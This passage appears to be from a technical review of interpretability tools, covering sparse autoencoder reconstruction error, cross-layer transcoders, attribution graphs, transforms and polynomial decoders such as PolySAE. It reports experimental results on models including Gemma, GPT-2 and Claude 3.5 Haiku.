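The second remedy was to predict the layer 20 error from autoencoder reconstructions of the model's earlier components. The residual stream at layer 20 is the sum of the stream at layer 19 and the outputs of the attention block and MLP that follow, and autoencoders already existed for all three. Each reconstruction predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total error. The layer 20 reconstruction itself predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this figure is misleading because the nonlinear error is partly calculated from that reconstruction.

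### The case against the encoder

A rival explanation is that the decoder's assumption is sound but the encoder is too weak. An autoencoder uses amortization, which means that it trains one encoder once and then applies it to every activation, instead of searching for the best code each time. The amortization gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best available sparse codes. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only when the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

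The three directions for tennis, a question and French text show why one linear step may not be flexible enough. Suppose at most two of the concepts are present at a time. The correct code can always be found by trying each pair of directions and keeping the pair that rebuilds the activation without negative values. But the encoder has to calculate the tennis latent with one fixed list of weights. To give the right value for tennis questions, those weights must be perpendicular to the question direction, d2, and to give the right value for French texts on tennis, they must be perpendicular to the French direction, d3. In two dimensions, only a list of zeros is perpendicular to both, and it gives zero for tennis too. TopK doesn't help, because it changes which latents are kept, not how the encoder calculates them.

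O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove a general version in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. Suppose activations have M dimensions and contain at most K of N concepts, where K ≥ 2 and K·log(N/K) ≤ M < N. Suppose also that the concepts' directions meet a standard condition that keeps different sparse codes from producing nearly the same activation. A search can then recover the codes, but an encoder with one linear step followed by a simple nonlinear function must get some of them wrong, because the linear step's output has only M independent dimensions while the codes vary in N.

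The theorem shows that a gap exists but not how large it is. It also covers every combination of up to K concepts, and an encoder might do well on the combinations that are common in real text. Still, the number of dimensions required suggests that the problem could be serious. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, apply the bounds from Garg and colleagues to a model with a million concepts, 100 of them present at once. About 920 dimensions would be enough for a nonlinear search, but linear recovery would need about 20,000, and a typical residual stream has 4,096.

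O'Neill and colleagues tested stronger encoders while keeping the ordinary linear decoder. They first used artificial data with 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, three present at a time. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer produced codes whose correlation with the true ones was nearly 10% higher than a standard encoder's. Searching for each code separately gave an even higher correlation. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, the encoder with the extra layer and classical sparse coding, which searches for codes during training, both found directions about 10% closer to the true ones than the standard encoder did. So a weak encoder can make the dictionary less accurate as well as the codes.

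They then trained three methods on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,896 latents.

| Method | Unexplained share | Active latents | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder with L1 penalty | 6.1% | 36 | about 0.6 |
| Encoder with an extra hidden layer | 5.5% | 31 | 0.83 |
| Search for each code | 7.0% | about 19 | about 0.6 |

The scores come from a test similar to detection, with GPT-4o as the judge. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that latents can be interpretable without a simple encoder. The large difference in scores is good evidence for that, but they compared their encoder only with the older L1 design and wrote the explanations from each latent's strongest activations. The scores also don't depend on whether later layers use a concept, so they don't settle Bricken and colleagues' worry that a strong encoder might find concepts the language model can't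 extract.

The diagnosis explains much less about the error itself. The extra hidden layer removed about a tenth of the unexplained variance in GPT-2, and gradient pursuit removed 3–5% in Gemma, so improving the encoder left most of the error in both models.

### When the dictionary is wrong

Barin-Pacela, Klindt and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the dictionary. They generated artificial activations from known directions and left certain combinations of concepts out of the training data. For example, the training data might combine concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data combined concept 1 with concept 3. They then checked whether a simple classifier could determine from the autoencoder's codes how strongly a chosen concept was present.

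FISTA is a search that improves each code in repeated small steps. With the true dictionary, it let the classifier reach about 97% accuracy on unseen combinations, for concept counts from 50 to 10,000. With an autoencoder's dictionary, FISTA recovered the concepts hardly any better than the autoencoder's own encoder, because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong and no choice of code values could make up for that.

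Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between searching for codes and adjusting the directions, did well with up to about 500 concepts. With 5,000, its directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, so the difficulty isn't specific to autoencoders.

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a real model, so the experiment on Gemma-2-2B could only compare how useful the codes were. Across eight text-classification tasks, classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy with codes from classical dictionary learning, 94.6% with codes from a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% with the raw activations. The ranking matches the one on the artificial data, but the differences are small. The tasks also contain no unseen combinations of concepts, where the weakness was greatest on the artificial data.

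With some dictionaries, a better encoder can substantially raise the loss recovered. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies dictionaries in which each direction has only a few nonzero numbers, to save storage. With seven nonzero numbers per direction, replacing the trained encoder with a step-by-step search raised the loss recovered by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B. The search helped most when the dictionary was most compressed, so these results are weak evidence of how much it would help an ordinary dictionary.

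Errors in the learned dictionary would also help explain why gradient pursuit barely reduced the nonlinear error in Gemma. If the autoencoder has learned a direction slightly wrong, even the best code for that dictionary gives an inaccurate reconstruction. Another possible explanation is that a sum of fixed directions might be the wrong description of that part of the activation.

### Errors inside a circuit

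The regressions measure how predictable the error is, but not how the language model uses it. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a study from the research programme AI Safety Camp, examines one case in Gemma-2-2B, where the correct next verb after "The girls that the assistants hate" is "go" rather than "goes". The researchers treated the latents and the error at each layer as separate parts of a circuit, much as transcoder studies do with error nodes. They then replaced some of these parts with their averages over many sentences and measured how the model's choice of verb changed.

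On their scale, 1 means the model prefers the correct verb as strongly as usual, and 0 means it does no better than when every part is replaced. They kept only sentences on which the model was confident, because the others gave very unstable scores. This left 16,433 of about 50,500 sentences and lowered one circuit's average score from 0.83 to 0.53.

Replacing the residual stream's errors at the last word, in all but the final two layers, lowered the score to 0.13. When the researchers kept those errors replaced but restored the original values of the 25 most important latents at layers 18 and 19, the score rose to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the exact procedure. Much of what the earlier errors contributed therefore seems to pass through autoencoder latents a few layers later, including one for plural subjects.

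The researchers favor the explanation that several layers build up such a concept together, and that the autoencoders can't represent it until it is complete. The errors might instead contain ordinary concepts that the autoencoders missed, or older and partly redundant versions of the same mechanism. Restoring the later latents would raise the score under all three explanations, so the experiment can't be used to choose between them.

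These results fit the linear part of the split if the errors contain unlearned concepts. The errors may instead matter only because removing them gives later layers activations unlike any they normally receive. Engels and colleagues describe earlier work in which reconstructions harmed a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. Follow-up work found no such difference when the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another. In the verb circuit, though, inserting the errors from a sentence with the other kind of subject pushed the model towards the other verb, so the errors must carry some information about the sentence. Nobody divided these errors into linear and nonlinear parts, which would have directly tested their connection to the linear part.

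The same study also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a vector, on statements such as "Bob: The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia". With the better of two training methods, probes trained on the full activation were more accurate than probes trained on the error. The initial method had given the opposite result. Information about a concept can evidently remain in the error, but these results are not evidence that it is concentrated there.

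Whether an error is linear or nonlinear doesn't show whether the concept behind it has a fixed direction. Suppose again that questions about tennis add something, in a direction of its own, that neither concept adds alone. An autoencoder with no latent for the combination would leave it out, and a projection would predict the missing part perfectly, so it would count as linear error although it comes from an interaction. A missing curve that occupies its own separate dimensions would also count as linear error. Error from a badly set threshold would count as nonlinear, even for a concept with an ordinary fixed direction. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a dense component to the autoencoder, or trying penalties other than sparsity, but their split doesn't show whether either would work better than an improved dictionary or a decoder that isn't a weighted sum.

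## Cross-layer transcoders and the replacement models built from them

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains at one point in the model. To follow a computation, a researcher also needs to know how the concepts at one layer produce those at the next. The MLP in between makes this difficult, because each concept affects thousands of neurons and each neuron's response also depends on the rest of the activation. The effect of "tennis" at layer 5 on "Wimbledon" at layer 6 can therefore differ from text to text.

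Transcoders avoid this difficulty by predicting what the MLP does. Let x be the vector that enters the MLP and y the vector that leaves it. The transcoder that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe computes

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec·z + b_dec,

and training minimizes ‖y − ŷ‖² plus an L1 penalty on z. Apart from its target, this is almost the same network as a sparse autoencoder. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which is what it adds to the residual stream.

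The calculation no longer involves the neurons. Suppose a latent at layer 5 has the value 2 and writes in the direction (1, 0), and a latent at layer 6 reads the stream with the weights (0.5, 1). The dot product of these two vectors is 0.5, so the first latent contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the second's input. The first latent's value may be different on another text, but the weight of 0.5 between them stays the same.

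### Skip transcoders

A transcoder with k active latents can respond to small changes in its input in at most k directions, whereas an MLP usually responds in many more. The skip transcoder in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* makes up for this with its direct linear path:

f(x) = W₂·TopK(W₁·x + b₁) + W_skip·x + b₂.

The matrix W_skip can compute the part of the MLP's function that is linear and the same on every text, so the latents can represent the rest. The table compares the tools with 32 active latents. The sparse autoencoders reconstruct the MLP's output, and the last column shows the increase in the language model's loss with each tool in place.

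| Model | Tool | Fuzzing score | Detection score | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Sparse autoencoder | 74.6% | 70.2% | 1.10% |
| Pythia-160M | Transcoder | 85.4% | 78.7% | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 80.9% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 77.2% | 71.7% | 1.50% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Skip transcoder | 85.7% | 79.4% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 80.5% | 75.8% | 1.60% |
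| Gemma 2 2B | Skip transcoder | 84.6% | 79.6% | 0.53% |

On Pythia, the plain transcoder had much more interpretable latents than the autoencoder, although it damaged predictions slightly more. Most of the gain in interpretability therefore came from changing the target. The gain in accuracy came from the skip path, but W_skip is a dense matrix with no latents to label, and nobody has interpreted it.

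### Writing to many layers

Training a separate transcoder at every layer produces a lot of repetition. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a concept written once makes up a smaller share of the stream unless later layers write it again. The transcoder at each of those layers then needs its own latent for the same concept.

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen and colleagues lets one latent do all of this writing. A latent reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder direction for that layer and each later one. If x^ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ and y^ℓ is the MLP's output there, the CLT computes

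a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ·x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ)·a¹ + W_dec^(2→ℓ)·a² + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ)·a^ℓ.

Training adjusts all layers together to minimize

Σ_ℓ ‖y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ‖² + λ·Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c·‖d_i^ℓ‖·a_i^ℓ),

where d_i^ℓ joins all the decoder directions of latent i at layer ℓ into one long vector, and c is a constant. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Once a latent is strongly active, shrinking it further hardly reduces the penalty, so the pressure towards values that are too low is weaker than with an L1 penalty. Because the penalty includes the length of d_i^ℓ, training doesn't have to hold the directions at length 1, as it does in a sparse autoencoder.

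A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs many decoder matrices. In a model with L layers, the latents at layer 1 need L decoder matrices, those at layer 2 need L − 1, and so on, for a total of L(L+1)/2. With 25 layers that is 325 matrices, compared with 25 for separate transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and that training one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours. They still found CLTs at least as good as per-layer transcoders for the same amount of training compute, because a CLT needs fewer latents to match their performance.

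Like a sparse autoencoder, a CLT assumes that concepts have fixed directions. It also assumes that the model computes a concept once and writes it to many later layers. A latent's value depends only on the stream at the layer where it reads, and its contribution to each later layer is proportional to that value. Suppose a latent at layer 3 represents a concept, and the model drops the concept at layer 6 because attention has brought in the word "not". The latent still writes to layer 10, so some other latent has to cancel it.

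A CLT replaces only MLPs and doesn't explain attention. Researchers analysing a CLT usually take as given which earlier tokens each attention head draws on.

### Replacing every MLP at once

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their largest CLT for the research model had 10 million latents, of which an average of 88 were active per token, and left 11.5% of the variance unexplained. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, of which an average of 235 were active per token, and left 21.7% of the variance unexplained. CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on reconstruction, sparsity and automated interpretability scores.

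A replacement model uses the CLT's predictions in place of every MLP's output, while attention runs as usual. This is a much harder test than inserting reconstructions at one layer, because an error at an early layer changes the inputs to later latents, and the CLT was not trained on activations altered this way.

Although the largest CLT explained nearly 90% of the variance at each layer, on average, the replacement model built from it had the same top choice for the next token as the original model on only about 50% of test prompts. The prompts came from ordinary training text, but the researchers kept only those on which the original model was right with less than 80% confidence. Leaving out the easy cases probably lowers the figure.

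Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a similar result for GPT-2 small. Its CLT had 589,824 latents, with 79 active on average, and reached 59% token accuracy.

### The local replacement model

A model that picks a different token half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer. For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which is corrected to agree with the original. They run the original model on the prompt and reuse three sets of numbers from that run:

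- Attention patterns, which are the weights that determine how much each head takes from each token.
- Normalization factors. Before each attention block and MLP, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, and the local model divides by the same number.
- Reconstruction errors. At every layer and token, an error node adds back y − ŷ, the part of the MLP's output that the CLT failed to predict.

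The local model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, but this is not evidence that the CLT is right, because ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y for any ŷ. A CLT with random weights would also give an exact local model. So would one that always predicted zero, with the error nodes supplying the entire output of every MLP.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the agreement also holds only for the prompt used to compute the errors. Suppose the MLP's output is (3, 1) and the transcoder predicts (2, 1), so the error node adds (1, 0). If we change a word in the prompt, the MLP's output might become (1, 2) and the prediction (2, 2). The local model still adds the old error and gives (3, 2), which is further from the MLP's new output than the prediction alone.

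Evidence for the CLT has to come from how little the error nodes contribute and from perturbation tests, which check whether the original model responds to changes as the local model predicts.

### Attribution graphs

With attention and normalization held fixed, the only nonlinear steps left in the local model are the latents' own thresholds. A latent's input is therefore a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model, and an attribution graph records them. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active latents, the error nodes and the logits, which are the scores of the possible next tokens. The edge from a latent s to a later latent t has the weight

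A(s→t) = a_s · Σ_ℓ (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ·J^ℓ·e_t.

Here a_s is the value of s, d_s^ℓ is the direction it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder direction of t. The matrix J^ℓ adds up every route from layer ℓ to the layer where t reads, both within the residual stream and through attention heads. The sum covers all the layers that s writes to before t reads. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to Gemma-3-4B, which handles images as well as text, with a separate transcoder for each layer.

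In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model completes the acronym in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths. Latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed latents that promote the right letter in the right position, and these feed latents that promote "DAG".

A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group related latents by hand, so the simple diagrams in the paper reflect human judgment as well as the CLT. For example, they combine three latents that respond to "digital" in different contexts, because all that matters here is that the word starts with D.

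The graphs are least useful when the interesting computation happens in attention. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it can't show that attention picked out that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traces the answer to the "B" in the list of options but leaves out how the model identified that option as correct.

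### How much influence comes from error nodes

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much this matters. The completeness score is the share of nodes' input that comes from latents and embeddings instead of error nodes, with more weight for nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output, counted over all paths, that starts at the prompt's tokens instead of at error nodes.

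The paper gives completeness and replacement scores for example graphs of one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The CLT's graph scored 0.80 for completeness and the per-layer transcoders' graph scored 0.78. Their replacement scores were much further apart, at 0.61 and 0.37.

Path length could explain most of this difference. If error nodes supply 20% of the input at every step, a path of three steps keeps 0.8³, or 51%, of its influence, and a path of seven steps keeps 21%. In example graphs for another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Raising the completeness scores to these powers gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. This rough calculation mixes two prompts, but it suggests that the CLT's advantage came mainly from shorter paths and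 only slightly from explaining more at each step.

Shorter paths are an advantage only if they match the model's own. The second prompt was "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", to which the answer is "Denmark". The per-layer graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen latents, which the CLT reduces to latents at layer 1. The per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two groups reinforce each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works as the per-layer graph shows, the CLT is unfaithful to it. CLTs do skip steps in a toy Boolean network whose workings are known.

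On some prompts, error nodes hide almost all of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt written with scrambled letters, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

### Replications on open models

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, have jointly reviewed their attempts to replicate the method. They report that CLTs generally achieved better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders on GPT-2, even with the same number of parameters, although the difference was not dramatic. They also list error nodes that block the tracing of important circuits as one of the method's main limitations.

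Two of the review's experiments are evidence against using reconstruction error to measure how much computation a transcoder captures. On GPT-2, skip transcoders had less reconstruction error than ordinary ones but no better replacement scores. This is probably because the skip path also carries forward errors from earlier layers. Carrying them forward improves the reconstruction but not the replacement score, which counts only what originates in earlier latents.

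In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a set of skip transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The unexplained variance barely changed (0.226 to 0.23), and the graph did not become more complete, as the replacement score dropped from 0.723 to 0.705.

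In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released an open library for training CLTs. Training one on Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers, took them 17 hours on eight H100 chips. They report that CLTs trained on this model and GPT-2 explained about 70–80% of the variance, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. Training directly for the replacement score gave unstable results, so they use reconstruction error as a substitute.

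Goodfire tested its GPT-2 CLT on a task that researchers had already partly explained in terms of neurons. After "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should choose a number greater than 11. The earlier work had found neurons that promote years later than the prompt's starting year, whatever it was. The CLT's most influential latents were active before large numbers in ordinary text, so their labels seemed to fit. However, the top latent promoted much the same years regardless of the starting year, and could favour 62 after a prompt with 90. Goodfire had picked the latents from a single prompt, so others may handle other years, but the CLT appears to split the task up differently from the neurons.

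CLTs for image models show a similar difference between reconstruction and replacement. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained them on CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. CLIP's image half is a transformer whose tokens are patches of the image, plus one summary token that it uses to classify the image. In one setting, the CLT explained 91% of the variance on average. Accuracy on a set of 100 image categories stayed at 61.7% when the CLT replaced all 12 MLPs at the summary token only. It fell to 51.1% when the CLT replaced them at every token, compared with 53.9% for per-layer transcoders. The 61.7% accuracy is weak evidence that a CLT can stand in for the MLPs, because the patch tokens still passed through the original MLPs and attention could copy information from them.

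Chatzoudis and colleagues also used the CLT to measure how much each earlier layer contributes to the final MLP's output. On another set of images, removing the highest-scoring layer's contribution from the reconstruction lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four layers' contributions preserved accuracy. They therefore describe the scores as faithful, but the test shows only which parts of the CLT's reconstruction matter. The original MLP computes its output at the final layer, and a CLT could attribute part of that output to an earlier layer simply because the information was already available there.

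McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of sparse autoencoders and skip transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release also includes CLTs. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders.

### Latents that copy neurons

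In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) question how much transcoders add to the neurons they replace. They examined 13 public per-layer transcoders and found many latents whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, the share of such latents rose from 6% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter one. These latents were active much more often than others and accounted for 58–83% of all latent activity in those layers.

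Shabalin and Piotrowski also built an alternative to the transcoder by keeping only an MLP's most active neurons and passing their output through one trained linear map. Its reconstruction error was much higher than a transcoder's, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the originals. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did clearly worse than transcoders on both measures, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same before they added the linear map.

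They then compared Jacobians. An MLP's Jacobian at a given activation is a matrix showing how much each output number changes for a tiny change in each input number. At one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron-like latents alone also scored about 0.3, while all the other latents together scored about 0.05.

The other latents also depended more on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million latents each that differed only in their random starting weights, and only about 22,000 latents had a close match in the other run. That is close to 20,480, the layer's neuron count when positive and negative activity are counted separately.

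Transcoders find some things that single neurons don't. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the researchers chose the best latent and the best neuron, then checked whether each was active on the phrase in the text that activated it most. The latent was active in 76% of cases, and the neuron almost never was. The researchers are unsure whether the model itself represents such phrases as units.

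Shabalin and Piotrowski offer preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections in CLTs are unfaithful. In two public CLTs, the more a latent relied on writing to later layers, the less it tended to resemble a neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This is weak evidence on its own, because a latent that accurately combined the work of neurons in several layers wouldn't resemble any one of them either.

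### Mixtures of linear transforms

Another criticism is that transcoders break a simple computation into too many pieces. To add 36 and 59, Haiku's CLT uses "lookup table" latents, such as one that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with something like rotations. A graph made of lookup tables can give the right answer for every sum without showing the helix or the rotations.

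The tables arise partly because a latent's input is the sum of a contribution from the first number and a contribution from the second. Suppose one latent had to detect every pair of numbers that adds up to 5. Its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 would have the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If the first two inputs were above zero, at least one of the other two would be as well, and the latent would also be active on a pair that adds up to 4 or 6. The CLT therefore needs an intermediate step with more specific latents.

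Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, propose replacing latents with small matrices. Their predicted MLP output is

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t·x − b_t)·U_t·V_t·x.

The direction e_t, the offset b_t and the nonlinear function φ determine whether transform t is active and how strongly. If it is active, the matrix U_t·V_t acts on the whole input x. A transcoder's output is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each latent, but the direction a transform writes in depends on x. Each matrix's rank, the number of independent directions it can write in, is kept between 32 and 512 to limit the number of parameters.

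At the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, these mixtures had less error than transcoders with the same number of parameters and active units. The smallest mixtures did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. On the 18-layer research model, the mixtures' Jacobians also matched the MLP's more closely than the transcoders' did, and the transcoders' match appeared to get worse as they grew. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield et al., 2025) describes a similar design that uses full-rank matrices with shared parameters. This design also balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders.

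Counting active units understates the complexity of the mixtures, however, because one transform of rank 512 can write in 512 independent directions. Ten active transforms are therefore a much longer description than ten active latents. The transforms are also an incomplete explanation on their own, because identifying the concepts they carry from one layer to the next requires a sparse autoencoder. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found it about as easy to describe when a transform is active as when a transcoder latent is. One transform, for example, is active on Spanish text. They found it harder to interpret what the transforms do. In one graph, a "Paris" latent received input from a "France" latent through a "France" transform, and the transform seems to add nothing to what the latents already show.

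## Polynomial, bilinear and deep decoders

In a sparse autoencoder, an active latent adds the same direction whatever else is active. Nonlinear decoders drop this assumption. Researchers try them because some concepts vary along a curve, and because some pairs of concepts may add something to the activation that neither adds alone.

### Concepts that lie along curves

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for curves in the layer 19 activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They filled sentence templates with different days, ages, temperatures and colours, recorded the activations, and plotted them along the few directions with the most variation. Activations for similar values lay close together. The days of the week formed a loop, and the colours formed a bowl-shaped surface with hue varying around it.

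They also tested whether the model uses these shapes. When they moved an activation in small steps from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. Other tasks, such as naming a colour from its hex code, gave similar results. The outputs also changed as predicted from the positions on the curve. This is stronger evidence than smoothness alone, because small changes to a network's activations usually cause small changes in its output.

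Evidence that concepts come in groups of directions is harder to interpret. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sorts GPT-2 activations from ordinary web text into 256 clusters and gives each cluster its own 16 directions. This explains 84.0% of the variance in new activations, compared with 74.5% for a single set of 256 directions. Different texts therefore use different small sets of directions, but this would also be true if concepts fit an ordinary sparse dictionary, where each text involves only a few of many concepts.

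A linear decoder can reconstruct points on a curve. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). A dictionary with one latent per day reconstructs every day exactly, and so does a dictionary with only three directions, d1, d2 and d3, spaced 120 degrees apart. For example, Tuesday, at (0.623, 0.782), is 1.07·d1 + 0.90·d2. The seven latents are easy to name because each stands for one day, but the list of active latents doesn't show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. The values of the three latents do give the position on the circle, though none of those latents stands for a day.

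Bhalla and colleagues call the compact solution "capture" and the one-latent-per-day solution "shattering". They also describe "dilution", in which many overlapping, partly redundant latents share the curve. On artificial data built from 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices, TopK autoencoders came closest to capture with about four active latents. With more active latents, they moved towards dilution.

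The team then trained autoencoders of five designs on Llama's activations and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. These needed many more latents for each curve than the curve has dimensions. On the curve for calendar years, some latents tracked the last digit, becoming active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a coherent account of a curve.

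Researchers can still identify the latents that share a curve afterwards by measuring how often they are active together or exclude one another. They used this method to recover the curves for temperature and colour, and to find a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues consider it a workaround, because many latents respond to several concepts, which makes the groups less distinct. In these autoencoders, curves mainly make the code harder to interpret rather than the activation harder to reconstruct.

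### Starbucks as a product or as a latent

PolySAE is an autoencoder whose decoder multiplies latents together, a design motivated by pairs of concepts such as "star" and "coffee". Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) argue in *PolySAE* that a weighted sum of these two can't distinguish the company Starbucks from a text that merely mentions both, and that an ordinary autoencoder therefore has to give the company its own latent.

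Let "star" be the direction (1, 0, 0) and "coffee" the direction (0, 1, 0), and suppose "Starbucks" produces the activation (1, 1, 1). Neither word alone produces anything in the third coordinate. The table compares four decoders.

| Decoder | Reconstruction of "Starbucks" | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| star + coffee | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| star + coffee + (star × coffee) in the third direction | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |
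| star + coffee + ReLU(star + coffee − 1) in the third direction | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |
| star + coffee + a separate "Starbucks" latent in the third direction | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |

All four also rebuild "star" alone and "coffee" alone without error. The product term removes the error on "Starbucks", but so does one extra latent in an ordinary weighted sum. The product needs two active latents, whereas a weighted sum can rebuild "Starbucks" with one that points along (1, 1, 1).

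The model may have combined "star" and "coffee" at an earlier layer, or it may have looked up the company from its name. Either process could produce the activation (1, 1, 1), so a researcher can't tell from the error which one took place. To find out, they would have to change "star" or "coffee" at an earlier layer and check whether the third coordinate disappears.

The product also fails to make the distinction that motivated it. Suppose a text mentions a star and a cup of coffee separately and produces the code (1, 1, 0). The star and coffee latents are both 1, so their product is 1 and the decoder wrongly adds the third direction. Any decoder, however complicated, gives the same output for the same code. Like an ordinary autoencoder, PolySAE can therefore distinguish the company from separate mentions of a star and coffee only if the latents differ.

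### PolySAE

PolySAE keeps the ordinary linear encoder. Its decoder computes

x̂ = b_dec + A·z + λ₂·B·(z⊗z) + λ₃·Γ·(z⊗z⊗z).

The list z⊗z contains the product of every pair of latents, and z⊗z⊗z contains the product of every three. Each column of B is the direction that one pair adds when both latents are active. The direction a latent contributes therefore depends on which other latents are active. Training also sets λ₂ and λ₃, which determine how much the products contribute to the output. If both are zero, PolySAE becomes an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

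A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, too many for each to have a separately learned direction. PolySAE therefore compresses the code first. A matrix U turns the latents into a shorter list u, with 768 numbers for GPT-2 small. The decoder squares and cubes only the first 64 of them:

B·(z⊗z) = C₂·(u₁², …, u₆₄²)

Γ·(z⊗z⊗z) = C₃·(u₁³, …, u₆₄³).

Squared terms are enough to produce products. If u₁ = (star + coffee)/√2 and u₂ = (star − coffee)/√2, then (u₁² − u₂²)/2 = star × coffee. The extra matrices add only about 3% more parameters, but all 134 million pairs share 64 output directions. Koromilas and colleagues see this sharing as an advantage because it makes the decoder reuse a few kinds of combination. Sharing also means the direction for star and coffee may partly be a by-product of fitting other pairs.

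The PolySAE paper compares PolySAE and ordinary versions of TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on four language models, always with 16,384 latents and 64 active. It evaluates them by sparse probing with one latent, scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. The table gives the TopK results. The errors are not normalized, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Error, ordinary | Error, PolySAE | Mean F1, ordinary | Mean F1, PolySAE |
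|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.52 | 0.55 | 67.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 | 0.04 | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 75.9% | 81.9% |
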